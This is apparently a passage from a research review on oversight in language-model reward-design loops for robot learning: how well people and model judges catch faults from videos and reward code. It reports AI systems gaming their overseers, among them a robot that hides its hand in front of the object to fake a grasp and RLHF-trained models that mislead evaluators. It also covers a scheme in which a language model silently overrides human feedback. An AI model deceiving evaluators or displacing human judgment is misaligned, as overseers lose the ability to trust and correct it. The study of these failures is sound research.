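The team first replaced the person with a simulated judge, which always picked the videos with the highest and lowest scores on the task's own measure. With this judge, ICPL did about as well as a version of Eureka that received the scores. The best and worst picks were apparently enough for the language model to write better rewards. Older methods that train a separate reward model from people's preferences mostly fell well short on the harder tasks, even with 15,000 comparisons.

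Seven volunteers with no experience of the tasks then replaced the judge, five of them on standard robot tasks. In the baseline run, the model also wrote 30 rewards but got no feedback between them. The team left out tasks that the model solved without feedback and one that people could not judge from video. The table shows how much the feedback improved the score on the remaining five tasks.

| Task | Gain with people | Gain with the simulated judge |
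|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| Ant | 19.2% | 28.8% |
| Shadow Hand | 13.3% | 39.6% |
| Allegro Hand | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Humanoid | 1.0% | 11.1% |
| Average as reported | 18.4% | 27.4% |

The average gain overstates how much people helped. The quadcopter's score is a negative number close to zero, so a small change, from −0.041 to −0.018, becomes a large percentage. Without that task, the average gain falls to about 9% with people and 21% with the simulated judge. The gains on Allegro Hand and Humanoid are far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The comparison may also favour the people, because the trials with volunteers used GPT-4o, while the earlier tests with the simulated judge, which also supplied the baseline figures, used an older GPT-4.

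On four of the five tasks, the volunteers did worse than the simulated judge, despite working with the newer model. The gap is largest on Shadow Hand, where a robot hand turns an object. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much mistaken or inconsistent choices hurt the results. However, the team graded the results by the same task score that the simulated judge used as its only criterion, and a person may reasonably care about other things.

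The scoring method matters more for oversight. The reported score is the highest that any reward reached on the task's own metric across all rounds of the five repeated runs, so the best policy counted even if a volunteer overlooked it. The trials therefore show whether people's choices led the model to write better rewards, but not whether a person would have chosen the right policy in the end.

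The remaining two volunteers worked on making a humanoid jump like a human, a task without a usable score. The usual result was a "leg-lift jump", in which the robot raises one leg and then pushes off with the other. With feedback, the rewards shifted towards bending and using both legs. A clear majority of 20 other volunteers preferred the jump from ICPL to one from the version without feedback. This is the same kind of evidence as for Eureka's running gait, but here the baseline had the same number of attempts as ICPL.

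### Faults that people could see

In all three projects, people's input changed what the loop produced, and in the Gran Turismo project it also affected rule-following. Collisions and cars leaving the track are visible on video, so the commenter had a fair chance of noticing them and asking for a change. This makes the racing work the closest of the three to a test of oversight.

These experiments do not directly test whether people notice faults, because nobody checked what the commenters would have missed. The faults arose by chance from the generated rewards, and the teams measured only how good the final policies were. No team inserted a policy with a known defect, such as a car that drove cleanly in the clip but cut a corner elsewhere on the track, to see whether people would still prefer it. An evaluator who always voted for the smoother-looking video could have raised the scores without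 noticing any hidden fault.

REvolve's data could answer part of this question. Its driving formula registers collisions, so the team could count how often evaluators preferred the policy with the worse collision record. The final ratings do not show this because they combine many people's votes. Combining votes helps the search by reducing the effect of any one evaluator's mistake, but it also hides how carefully each person looked.

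The teams' feedback methods also gave evaluators little room to reject every option. In REvolve, an evaluator who dislikes both videos can only call a tie, which leaves the ratings unchanged if the two policies were rated equally. If all six of ICPL's videos show a bad jump, the least bad one still becomes the good example for the next round. Elo ratings are relative too, so even if every policy in a group drives too close to parked cars, one will still be rated highest. REvolve does have one absolute standard, since the search can stop early once a policy reaches the level of human driving, but evaluators have no way to declare that a search has failed.

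### Loops with a model in the person's place

The automatic versions in REvolve's comparison relied on formulas and training statistics, which cannot describe a gait or a driving style. Vision-language models have since taken over much of the work people did in these experiments, including the critique.

The clearest example is RDA (Reward Design Agent), a loop in which a vision-language model scores the rollouts and explains the failures. In the package task, one policy moved the box by leaning on it with its torso. The model detected from the images and logged contact values that the hands barely touched the box. The next reward function gave credit for pushing the box forward only while both hands touched it. A person could have made the same comment, though someone with only the video would not have had the contact values.

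Lee and colleagues report that on four humanoid tasks, average alignment with the instruction was 0.70 for RDA and 0.47 for Eureka, on a scale from 0 to 1. RDA's success rate was slightly lower. The two methods were close on 12 simpler robot-arm tasks. In an ablation on two tasks, adding visual analysis to a Eureka-like loop raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, far more than any other component did.

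However, no person rated the alignment. GPT-5 guided the search, and GPT-4.1 scored the videos on a five-point scale. Both models come from OpenAI and may share blind spots, so GPT-4.1 could miss faults that GPT-5 missed during the search. RDA's advantage on the package task is easy to believe, since throwing a box looks different from pushing it. The figures are less convincing for faults that the images do not show clearly.

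The BIRD comparison tested such loops on a larger scale. It ran six published methods on up to 21 robot tasks, mostly with a limit of 40 trained policies per search, and used the same model, Claude Opus 5, to write all the rewards. It also included two new methods the team developed from RDA. ERA-S selects candidates by the reward that comes with the benchmark. ERA-U selects them by the model judge's rating of how fully the policy completed the task, and has no access to the benchmark's reward or score. Among other changes to RDA, ERA-U shows the judge simulator readings alongside the images.

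*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ranks ERA-S first overall. According to the paper's text, ERA-U ranked above every method that uses the benchmark's own signal except REvolve, but its ranking puts ERA-U second, ahead of REvolve. ERA-U and REvolve are close either way, and a loop that relies on a model judge now competes with loops that have access to the official score.

No person took part in any of the ranked searches, so the ranking does not show that the model judge can replace people. BIRD ran REvolve, the strongest of the published methods, in its version without human votes. In the original experiments, human evaluators improved REvolve's results on all three tasks. Nobody has yet compared the version with human votes to ERA-U.

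People influenced the design of ERA-U's loop rather than the individual rewards. The researchers tried 24 versions of the loop, compared their success rates on four tasks and used their own judgment to decide which versions to build on. The ranking stayed the same when they left out those four tasks.

BIRD also found that the judge was less accurate on better policies, which matters for any loop of this type. The team compared the judge's completion ratings with the benchmark scores of the same rollouts. For low-scoring policies, the judge was about as accurate as two human raters. For high-scoring policies, its average error almost doubled, to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23. A successful search produces more high-scoring policies as it goes on, so the judge becomes less reliable when it has to choose between good candidates. The team warns against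 relying on current model feedback as the only form of oversight.

### A model that corrects the person

In the Gran Turismo prompt, the person's comments are the "ground truth" for the language model. *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Nazir and Banerjee, 2025) proposes the reverse, with a model that checks the person's feedback and overrides it. The question of who decides is the same, though the setting differs slightly. The person scores the agent's individual actions, and these scores are added to the reward, with no generated reward code.

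At each step $t$, the person gives a score $\hat r_t^{HF}$. A language model receives this score with a description of what happened, and either accepts it or flags it as biased. The score that counts is then

$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} \hat r_t^{HF} & \text{if the model detects no bias} \\ \hat r_t^{LLM} & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat r_t^{LLM}$ is the model's own score. In one printed example, a simulated car crashed and the feedback score was 4.0. The model flagged this as biased and replaced it with −1.5.

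There is a reasonable argument for having a language model correct people's feedback. People's feedback varies with mood and fatigue, and a few bad scores can spoil a policy. Nazir and Banerjee argue that the biases of language models are more systematic and therefore easier to audit. In a motorway driving simulation, feedback that favoured aggressive driving cut the agent's average reward from 28.5 to 5.9. When the model corrected the same kind of feedback, the average returned to 28.5.

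No people took part in this experiment, however. The "human" feedback came from fixed rules, one set for balanced driving and two for risky driving, so the bias was built in and extreme. The model, Mistral 7B, was small even then. The corrected feedback, the balanced rules and the model's own scores all led to the same average reward, 28.472, which suggests that the three agents drove the same way and that the test could not tell the methods apart.

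Some results also undermine the idea that the researchers knew which feedback was biased. When the aggressive scores first went through a learned reward model, the agent reached 29.4, the highest figure in the main comparison. In a second environment, where a robot arm reaches for a target, one of the risky rule sets produced better results than the balanced one.

The proposal would affect oversight more than performance. The person's score would count only when the model flagged no problem with it, so the person would lose influence when the two disagree, which is when a human check is most valuable. Sterz and colleagues would say that this person lacks causal power in the cases that matter, because the system can discard their score.

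The printed prompt also includes no definition of bias or statement of what the person wants, so the model has to judge whether a score is wrong by its own idea of good driving. This works for a crash with a score of 4.0. But a person might give low scores to a robot that moves quickly around a patient, while the task's own reward favours speed. The model could treat these scores as a bias against efficient movement and replace them, removing the only signal of the person's concern. Because the replacement is automatic, the person might not find out.

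A model could check human feedback by flagging scores that may be mistakes, with reasons, for the person to confirm or change. That would catch slips such as the reward for the crash and leave real disagreements to the person. Nazir and Banerjee compared four ways of combining human and model feedback, and none worked like this.

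## What people can judge from videos of the trained agent

In most reward design loops, people judge the agent mainly or only from video. REvolve's evaluators compared short clips, ICPL's volunteers chose among six videos, and the commenter in the Gran Turismo work watched races. Whether these people could have caught a bad policy depends on how much of its behaviour is visible in a video. Several teams have data on this from comparing people's judgments of videos with simulator measurements or other people's judgments.

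### Ratings compared with the simulator's score

The team behind BIRD made the most direct comparison. They chose 257 clips of policies from reward design methods, covering 22 tasks and a range of scores within each task. The simulator had scored every filmed episode. Two of the paper's authors rated the clips in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They used five-point scales to rate completion (whether the robot had done the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it had done the task the way they expected).

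The table compares the completion ratings with the scores, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the ratings and the scores put the clips in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | What the robot does | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | An arm presses, pushes and opens things | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
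| Gym MuJoCo | Simple bodies run, hop, swim or balance | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | An arm feeds, washes or scratches a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Agreement is highest on Meta-World, where a viewer can see, for example, whether a drawer is open. It is lower on the MuJoCo tasks, several of which depend on speed or distance, which are hard to estimate by eye.

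The averages suggest opposite explanations for the two lowest correlations. On the assistive tasks, people gave higher scores than the simulator did. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but raters often couldn't tell from the camera distance whether the tool touched its target, so this result is evidence against judging from video. On the humanoid tasks, people gave much lower scores than the simulator, which used the benchmark's own reward. That reward favours upright, forward-moving behaviour, but the raters did not regard what they saw as walking or crawling, so this result is mostly evidence against the benchmark.

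The study is small, and its figures are rough. Both raters knew the tasks and the purpose of the study, so they may have known what to look for better than an ordinary reviewer would. The 95% interval for the assistive correlation runs from 0.00 to 0.76, and the humanoid figure covers only two tasks. The raters had just 24 clips in common, and their completion ratings on these correlated at 0.83 but matched exactly on only 42%. Their naturalness ratings correlated at 0.54 on 17 shared clips.

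Some of the disagreement about naturalness arises because individual raters are inconsistent. When the interface showed a rater the same clip again without warning, the two naturalness ratings correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.91 for completion. A loop that relies on one person's judgment of naturalness would therefore get somewhat different instructions from that person on another day.

### A painful scratch and a strange walk

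In one assistive task, a robot arm has to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A policy from one of the automated searches scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The BIRD team notes that this would cause severe pain, citing an international standard for robots that work alongside people.

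Contact force is one of the quantities the team describes as hard to see, so a reviewer who watched the tool reach the right place on video could approve this policy in good faith. The information was available in the simulator, however. Assistax also comes with a second reward that reflects human preferences, and the policy scored poorly on it, so anyone who checked that score could easily have caught the fault.

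The humanoids, by contrast, could earn a high reward while moving unnaturally. The benchmark's walking reward multiplies terms for an upright posture, a forward speed near one metre per second and low effort, none of which requires the robot to take steps. Nine of the 67 humanoid clips earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their way forward. Raters gave the lowest possible value in 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on these tasks and marked all 73 as high confidence.

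To check whether this was a quirk of training, the team wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backward and one that rocks in place. Both earned a comparable reward. A loop that selects by this reward would keep such policies, but a person would reject them after a few seconds of video. Video is enough for people to catch faults of this kind, which the score misses.

Asking reviewers how sure they are and checking only the doubtful ratings would not have worked well in the BIRD data as a way to tell the two situations apart. High-confidence completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.19 on average, medium-confidence ratings by 0.32 and low-confidence ratings by 0.27. These differences are uncertain, and the benchmark is not always right, but the low-confidence ratings were no worse than the medium-confidence ones.

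People were better than the model judge at noticing when a clip could not be judged. The raters flagged 13 records as impossible to judge, and the team left them out, while the model judge scored clips whose camera angles hid the outcome. The team also found inaccurate task descriptions, which would mislead both people and models. A reviewer's ability to recognise a useless view helps only if the loop gives them a way to report it. REvolve and ICPL let reviewers choose a preferred video or a tie, but not "I can't tell".

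### How often people agree with one another

Ma and colleagues at Sony AI measured how much human judges agreed with each other to find out whether a model could replace them. They picked ten rounds at random from their main experiment, each with five agents and therefore ten possible pairs. Ten people who knew the racing game each watched videos of 20 to 30 pairs and chose the agent in each pair that better fitted the instruction to win while driving fairly. At least two people judged every pair.

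Two people watching only the videos agreed on 78.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The model judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with people on 74.1% when it received both the video and frame-by-frame data from the game, 71.5% with the data alone, and 63.0% with the video alone. In 2025, people were therefore much better than the model at judging from video.

A simple model gives an idea of what 78.5% means. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each person finds it with probability $p$, and that people make mistakes independently of one another. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

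$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.785$$

This gives $p \approx 0.88$. On the same assumptions, the model judge would be right about 82% of the time with video and data, and about 67% with video alone.

The assumption that mistakes are independent is the weak point. If a fault does not show on video, everyone misses it and agreement stays high. Ma and colleagues treat agreement among people as an upper limit on how well the model could do, which makes sense if people's preferences are the target but less sense for catching faults. A model that detects from the data that a car left the track for half a second may disagree with the people who missed it, which would lower its agreement rate even though it was right.

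Annotators can also agree closely about something a video barely shows. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of robot videos, half of them from a standard set of simulated tasks. All three chose the same video in 78.5% of the pairs from that set and in 80.0% of the rest, compared with 25% for random choices. They were asked to judge smoothness, continuity, task completion and "Force / Effort Control", but they could see force only through its side effects, such as jerky or hesitant movement. About a third of the pairs also compared a success with a failure, which is an easy choice. The agreement shows that people interpreted the visible cues in the same way, but it would have been just as high if those cues had nothing to do with how hard the robots gripped.

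People's preferences also reflect things that the usual scores miss. The evaluators in *RoboArena* (2025), a project that tests policies on real robots, estimated how much of the task each of two policies had completed and said which policy they preferred. In 11% of comparisons, the preference did not match their estimates. One evaluator, for example, preferred a policy that moved decisively over one that "solved the task by chance after multiple attempts", although both almost completed it. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar rewards from the environment. Some of these differences are surely noise, but the *RoboArena* evaluator was right to prefer the decisive policy, because a robot that succeeds by luck is worse.

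Models that judge agents from video can miss important differences in how well the agents do a task. Sadikoglu and colleagues had a video model score robot dogs that several methods had trained to trot, and also computed the quality of each gait from the simulator. The dog trained with Eureka's reward got 4.67 out of 5 from the video model and 79.6% on the simulator's measure, while the dog trained with the reward from *Language to Rewards* got 4.61 and only 9.8%. The simulator's measure multiplies survival, speed, foot coordination and smoothness, so one bad factor can bring it close to zero, and a dog that trots at the wrong speed might look fine on video. Still, someone choosing by the video score would have had little reason to prefer either policy.

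### Policies that learn to look right

In the examples so far, the camera angle hid the fault by accident. Training can also produce behavior that hides a fault from the camera. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents from people's choices between pairs of short clips. A program learned a reward that best explained the choices, and the agent then trained on that reward. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

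The people rewarded clips that looked like grasping, and the robot could produce such clips more easily by placing its hand in the line of sight than by closing its fingers around something. The reward's one error was that it did not distinguish between the two, because the camera could not show the difference. Training led the robot to exploit this error, which did not require any notion of deceiving anyone.

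In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models and took careful measurements of the human evaluators. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward derived from people's judgments. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which evaluators had ten minutes to judge and could run on their own test cases.

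Training made the outputs more convincing but hardly more correct. Evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. With a different reward, the share rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain the increase. Many of the wrong programs now passed every test an evaluator thought of. They were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on those tests even more.

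A later critique weakens the paper's claim that ordinary training causes this. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the model that supplied the reward for the question-answering task never saw the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check the answer. The language model being trained saw only a cut-off version of the passage. In about 86% to 88% of cases, this version did not contain enough information to answer the question, so in most cases the model could only learn to sound right.

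The critics then repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no gain. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or the programming experiment, although they found cut-off inputs in the programming experiment too. They also accept that training on human approval can in principle reward a model for misleading people.

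Chandna and his co-authors' objection matters less for reward design than for chatbots. They regard a judge without the information needed to tell right from wrong as a serious bug, and any competent developer would fix it. But a person who has to judge contact force from a video is in much the same position. So the corrected result is encouraging for tasks such as opening a drawer, where the video shows whether the agent succeeded, and the original result remains a warning for tasks such as scratching an arm, where it often doesn't. The measurements of the evaluators also stand, whatever produced the outputs. Experienced people who were paid for accuracy and had the passage or program in front of them accepted about half to two-thirds of the wrong outputs once those outputs had become convincing.

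The pressure to please the viewer is weaker in a reward design loop than in either of these systems. The 2017 backflip agent trained directly on a reward fitted to about 900 human choices. In the Gran Turismo loop, the language model received three comments per run, and each policy trained on the generated reward, with no direct incentive to please the viewer. But the viewer still chooses between policies, and if one that only looks good wins, the next round's candidates can inherit its fault.

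### Whether better displays would help

An obvious remedy is to give people more to look at. A force reading beside the video would have exposed the scratching robot, and a second camera would have shown that the hand was only in front of the object. In 2017, OpenAI's researchers drew thick white lines into the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. They report that this dealt with the problem but give no figures.

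Yu and colleagues left one task out of the ICPL trials with people. In it, a robot dog has to follow randomly chosen commands, and people could not tell from the videos whether it had followed them. Each command is a target speed forward, sideways and in turning, so a viewer would have to know the current target and estimate three speeds by eye. Two arrows over the dog, one for the commanded motion and one for the actual motion, might have made the task easy to judge. Leaving it out was reasonable for a test of ICPL, but it means that the trials with people cover only tasks that people can judge by eye and provide little evidence about others.

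There is good evidence that extra information helps model judges. In the Gran Turismo study, adding the game's data to the video raised GPT-4.1's agreement with people by 11 percentage points. Most of that gain came from the data, since adding video to the data alone raised agreement by less than three points. The BIRD team recommends giving model judges the quantities that a task depends on, such as velocity when the task is about speed. They did not separately test the simulator readings that ERA-U gives its judge. They also report that no method, including ERA-U, was consistently successful and natural on the assistive and humanoid tasks, so giving the judge readings was evidently not enough to fix the loop's results there.

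People may judge differently when they also see numbers. The closest test is in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), where five volunteers compared clips on a screen that displayed each clip's total reward. The team meant the total to help in unclear cases. In the kind of comparison where it should have helped, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. They may have been right, since the total measured only what the reward's author had thought of. But a reviewer who judged by appearance in the same way when the number was a contact force would approve the scratching robot despite the evidence on the screen. The result may not carry over, because a reading in newtons next to a pain limit is harder to dismiss than an abstract total. Every volunteer saw the totals, so the study had no comparison group.

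Two other studies changed the judging procedure rather than what the judges see. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) required evaluators to write down why they preferred one robot video to another, and reports that this made their judgments more accurate, but doesn't give the size of the effect. This is easy to copy, and REvolve's tick boxes already partly do it. In *DAPPER* (2025), GPT-5 judged pairs of three-second robot clips from three still frames each, and its labels were right only about 60% of the time. Choosing pairs that were easier to tell apart improved accuracy by about 20%. A search can do this early on, when candidates differ widely. Towards the end, the remaining candidates may differ mainly in something hard to see, yet that comparison decides which policy goes onto a robot.

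None of these teams showed one group the plain video and another group the same video with force, speed or a second camera angle added, and compared how many faults each group caught. The BIRD clips would suit such an experiment because the simulator already scores each one.

Unlike a video, readings can also summarise many episodes. The scratching robot's force exceeded 3 kilonewtons at one point in an episode, but a reviewer who watched a gentler episode would have seen no reason to worry. A simulator can report the highest force across a thousand episodes in a single line.

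However, someone has to decide which readings to show. An engineer who knows that force matters can display it, but can also add a force limit to the fitness score, so that the loop automatically rejects any policy that exceeds it. Displays are therefore most useful for quantities that matter but have no obvious limit, such as how closely a car may follow another, because a person has to judge the number in context. If nobody thought to measure a fault, the reviewer has only the video, which is sometimes enough, as with the flailing humanoids.

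## What people can judge from the reward code

Reading the reward code could reveal problems that a video doesn't show. For example, a careful reader can notice that a reward has no penalty for contact force, whichever episode was recorded. Ma and colleagues call Eureka's rewards "white-box", in contrast to neural reward models, which output a number without showing how they computed it. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) also calls rewards written as programs relatively interpretable and easy to modify. It adds that if the program has no access to something important, the reward can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour.

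A person can read a reward function without being able to judge how well it will work. All eight rewards in BIRD's button-pressing round ran without errors, but the policies trained on them succeeded in between 0% and 89% of attempts, depending on the reward. BIRD did not test whether an engineer could tell the best rewards from the worst by reading the code before training.

### How experts weigh rewards

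*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which most reward designers called their own results suboptimal. In a controlled study, Booth and colleagues also found that experts designing rewards tended to ask how good each action was in each situation, whereas training maximises the total reward over a whole run. This habit led to rewards that specified the wrong task. Experts also fitted their rewards to one learning algorithm, so a reward that works well in one setup may fail in another, and the code alone doesn't show this.

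*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that shows why judging one action at a time goes wrong. An agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid puzzle, and a language model wrote a reward that gave it 0.02 for every step forward. Someone reading the code line by line might approve this, since moving forward is sensible. But if reaching the goal earned 1 point, 50 forward steps would earn just as much, and the agent could keep walking. The trained agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time.

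A reader can rule out this fault if the bonus has a particular mathematical form. Let $\Phi(s)$ measure progress in state $s$, such as closeness to the goal, and let the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ be $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Over a run of $T$ steps, each step's gain cancels the next step's loss, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

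An agent that walks in a circle ends where it began, so it gains nothing (and loses a little if $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is positive). A reader can check this without training anything, as with the loops of stages in ARM-FM's reward machines. However, neither the model-written rewards that Wang and colleagues studied nor Eureka's had to follow this form.

### A score for agreement with preferences

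Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed a score to help practitioners judge rewards. Their trajectory alignment coefficient measures how far a reward orders recorded runs in the same way as a person does. In the version that the Gran Turismo loop uses, a person or a model judge first compares $N$ pairs of runs. The program then computes the average reward per step for each run under the candidate reward, and counts the number of pairs $P$ in which the preferred run also has the higher reward. The coefficient is

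$$\sigma = \frac{2P - N}{N}$$

The score is 1 if the reward agrees with every preference, −1 if it disagrees with all of them, and 0 if it does no better than chance. A team can compute it from stored runs alone, before training with the new reward.

Suppose a robot presses a button, and the reward is $4 \times \text{pressed} + \text{closeness} - w \times \text{force}$. A person prefers the four runs below in the order listed, which gives six pairs. For simplicity, each run gets one total reward.

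| Run | Pressed | Closeness | Force | Reward with $w = 0.6$ | Reward with $w = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses gently | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Presses too hard | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Stops just short | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hardly moves | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With $w = 0.6$, the reward agrees on all six pairs, and the coefficient is 1. With $w = 0.8$, stopping just short earns more than pressing too hard, so the reward agrees on five pairs and the coefficient falls to $(10 - 6)/6 \approx 0.67$.

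The coefficient reflects only the runs that someone has recorded and compared. If none of the runs had involved a hard press, a reward with no force term would also have scored 1. The same can happen if the person compares videos that don't show how hard the robot presses.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners choosing among existing rewards. With the coefficient, participants reported a significantly lower mental workload and were more likely to choose rewards that improved the policy. The study is small, but it suggests that practitioners choose less well without such help. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), tested the coefficient as an aid to designing rewards by hand. The coefficient helped participants design effective rewards, but they still went through 40 versions.

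In the Gran Turismo study, the coefficient needed around 100 preferences to do comfortably better than guessing at which of two rewards would produce the agent that the model judge preferred. Ma and colleagues tested this by drawing smaller sets from the 400 preferences they had collected from the judge across their experiments. The loop collected ten per round, so the coefficient was based on 10 preferences in the second round and 30 in the fourth. They conclude that the filter probably contributed little to their results.

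A hundred comparisons is feasible for people, since five of REvolve's evaluators made that many in one generation. But the figure comes from one racing game and a model's preferences, and another task might need more or fewer.

### Good rewards that look unfamiliar

On present evidence, experts can't reliably judge how well a reward will work by comparing it with one they would have written themselves. When Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with experts' rewards for the same tasks, the two were less correlated on harder tasks. They suggest that human rewards are further from optimal on those tasks, which leaves more room for different and better ones. In the few cases where the correlation was negative, Eureka's rewards performed significantly better than the experts'.

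The Gran Turismo team measured how closely each reward from its main experiment resembled the one that experts had refined for GT Sophy. The correlation between resemblance and the agent's finishing position was −0.177, which is too weak to help a reviewer. These agents had trained for a fifth as long as the final ones.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a different measure, the EPIC distance, which ignores differences between two rewards that cannot affect which policy is best. The distance is 0 if two rewards favour the same policies and about 0.7 if they are unrelated. On the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, generated rewards were about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Generated rewards may therefore be less strange than they look to a reader, although Eureka's correlations came from other tasks and an older model.

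Five rounds of revision did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's. In 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. Closeness did not predict success either, with an average correlation of −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on the simpler MuJoCo tasks.

A reviewer therefore cannot judge a reward by how familiar it looks. But "better" in all these comparisons means a better score on the task's own measure or a better finishing position. An expert may have left a term out of a reward because it leads to unwanted behaviour that the score does not penalise, so an unfamiliar term might be worth questioning even if the policy scores well.

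### Changed weights and new terms

Later rounds in BIRD mostly adjusted coefficients, the numbers that set the size or steepness of each term. These changes are short and easy to find in the code, but they are harder to judge than new terms. If a revision adds a force penalty to the button reward, a reader can see that force now matters and ask whether it should. If the next revision raises the penalty's weight from 0.6 to 0.8, the purpose of the reward looks the same. The reader would need to know how much force the robot typically uses to realise that pressing too hard now gets less reward than missing the button.

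The person may even want that change, because near a patient, missing the button could be better than pressing it too hard. The weight determines this trade-off, although the code doesn't make it explicit.

One of Eureka's printed examples contains both kinds of change. For a robot hand that turns an object, GPT-4 rewarded a small rotation error $d$ with $e^{-20d}$ and later changed this to $e^{-30d}$. At an error of 0.1, the reward falls from 0.135 to 0.050. The new version rewards precision more selectively, but gives a hand that is still far from the target less to learn from. Whether this helps depends on how far the hand usually is from the target during training, which people can't tell from the code.

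The same revision corrected a more obvious error. As printed, the first version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so the hand earned more by staying away from the object. A careful reader could have caught this from the code, without training anything. The revision made the reward grow as the fingertips got closer. It also added the "angular velocity penalty" that shrinks as the object spins faster. New terms can therefore mislead too, but a reader can at least check them against a stated purpose.

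Much of the variation among the Gran Turismo rewards also came from the weights. The team sorted the terms of 200 generated rewards into categories. Every reward included terms for avoiding collisions, staying on the track and moving forward, and 91% included one for smooth driving, so a reviewer checking for the main terms would have found them every time. By adjusting only the weights, the team could make nearly all the rewards match the best one almost perfectly on a set of recorded laps.

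Matching the best reward on those laps did not guarantee the same driving. The team took the final rewards from two poorly performing runs, retuned their weights and trained new agents. In one case, performance improved. In the other, the agent finished in better positions but collided more often than the agent trained on the best reward. This may be because collisions take up little of a lap, so a reward can match the best one almost everywhere and still differ in the moments that matter most for safety.

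Under the prompt for revising these rewards, the language model may change a weight or edit, remove or add a term, but it must avoid major edits and new terms unless absolutely necessary. When it changes a weight, it must write down the old and new values with a short explanation. These rules make changes easy to track from round to round, but a reviewer still cannot tell from the two numbers how the agent's driving will change.

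### Users who watched and experts who read

*ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring both what viewers think of the robot and what readers think of its code. Freelancers watched a simulated robot arm and asked for changes in their own words, such as "go slower, that's stressful to watch". A language model restated each request precisely, another step planned the reward in stages, and a second model wrote the code. The system trained policies on several versions. The freelancer picked the best video and said whether they were more satisfied than with the previous one. The team collected 116 requests in 35 sequences.

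Robotics experts separately rated each step of the translation on a seven-point scale, without scoring the resulting behaviour. The table gives their average ratings as percentages.

| Measure | Short tasks (80 requests) | Longer tasks (36 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Users more satisfied than before | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Restated request matches the original | 95.7% | 80.0% |
| Plan matches the restated request | 87.3% | 90.0% |
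| Code matches the plan | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| Product of the three ratings | 78.1% | 78.6% |

Srivastava and colleagues summarise these results as 86% satisfaction and a 78% match between request and code. The 86% is the share of requests (about 100 of 116) after which the user was more satisfied than before, so a user could count as satisfied even if the robot still did the task badly. Users also chose the best of several videos first, which raises the figure.

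The 78% is an average of graded scores, not the share of rewards that were right. If experts rated each of the three steps at 92%, the product would be $0.92^3 \approx 78\%$, even though no step had a serious fault.

It also leaves out requests that the experts found hard to interpret. Multiplying the three average ratings in the table gives about 71% for the short tasks and 60% for the longer ones. The reported figures can be higher partly because the average of many products differs from the product of averages. But leaving out the difficult requests probably made a large difference on the longer tasks, where the restated requests scored lowest. People often make vague requests, so the lower figures may be closer to what a user would experience.

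The eight-point difference does not show that 8% of users were happy with code that did the wrong thing, because the two numbers measure different things. The averages also do not show whether the satisfied users were the ones whose code scored well. To find out, the team would have to report how often users were satisfied with rewards that the experts marked down. The difference is consistent with the idea that people can like a result without the code closely matching their request, but it also fits many other patterns.

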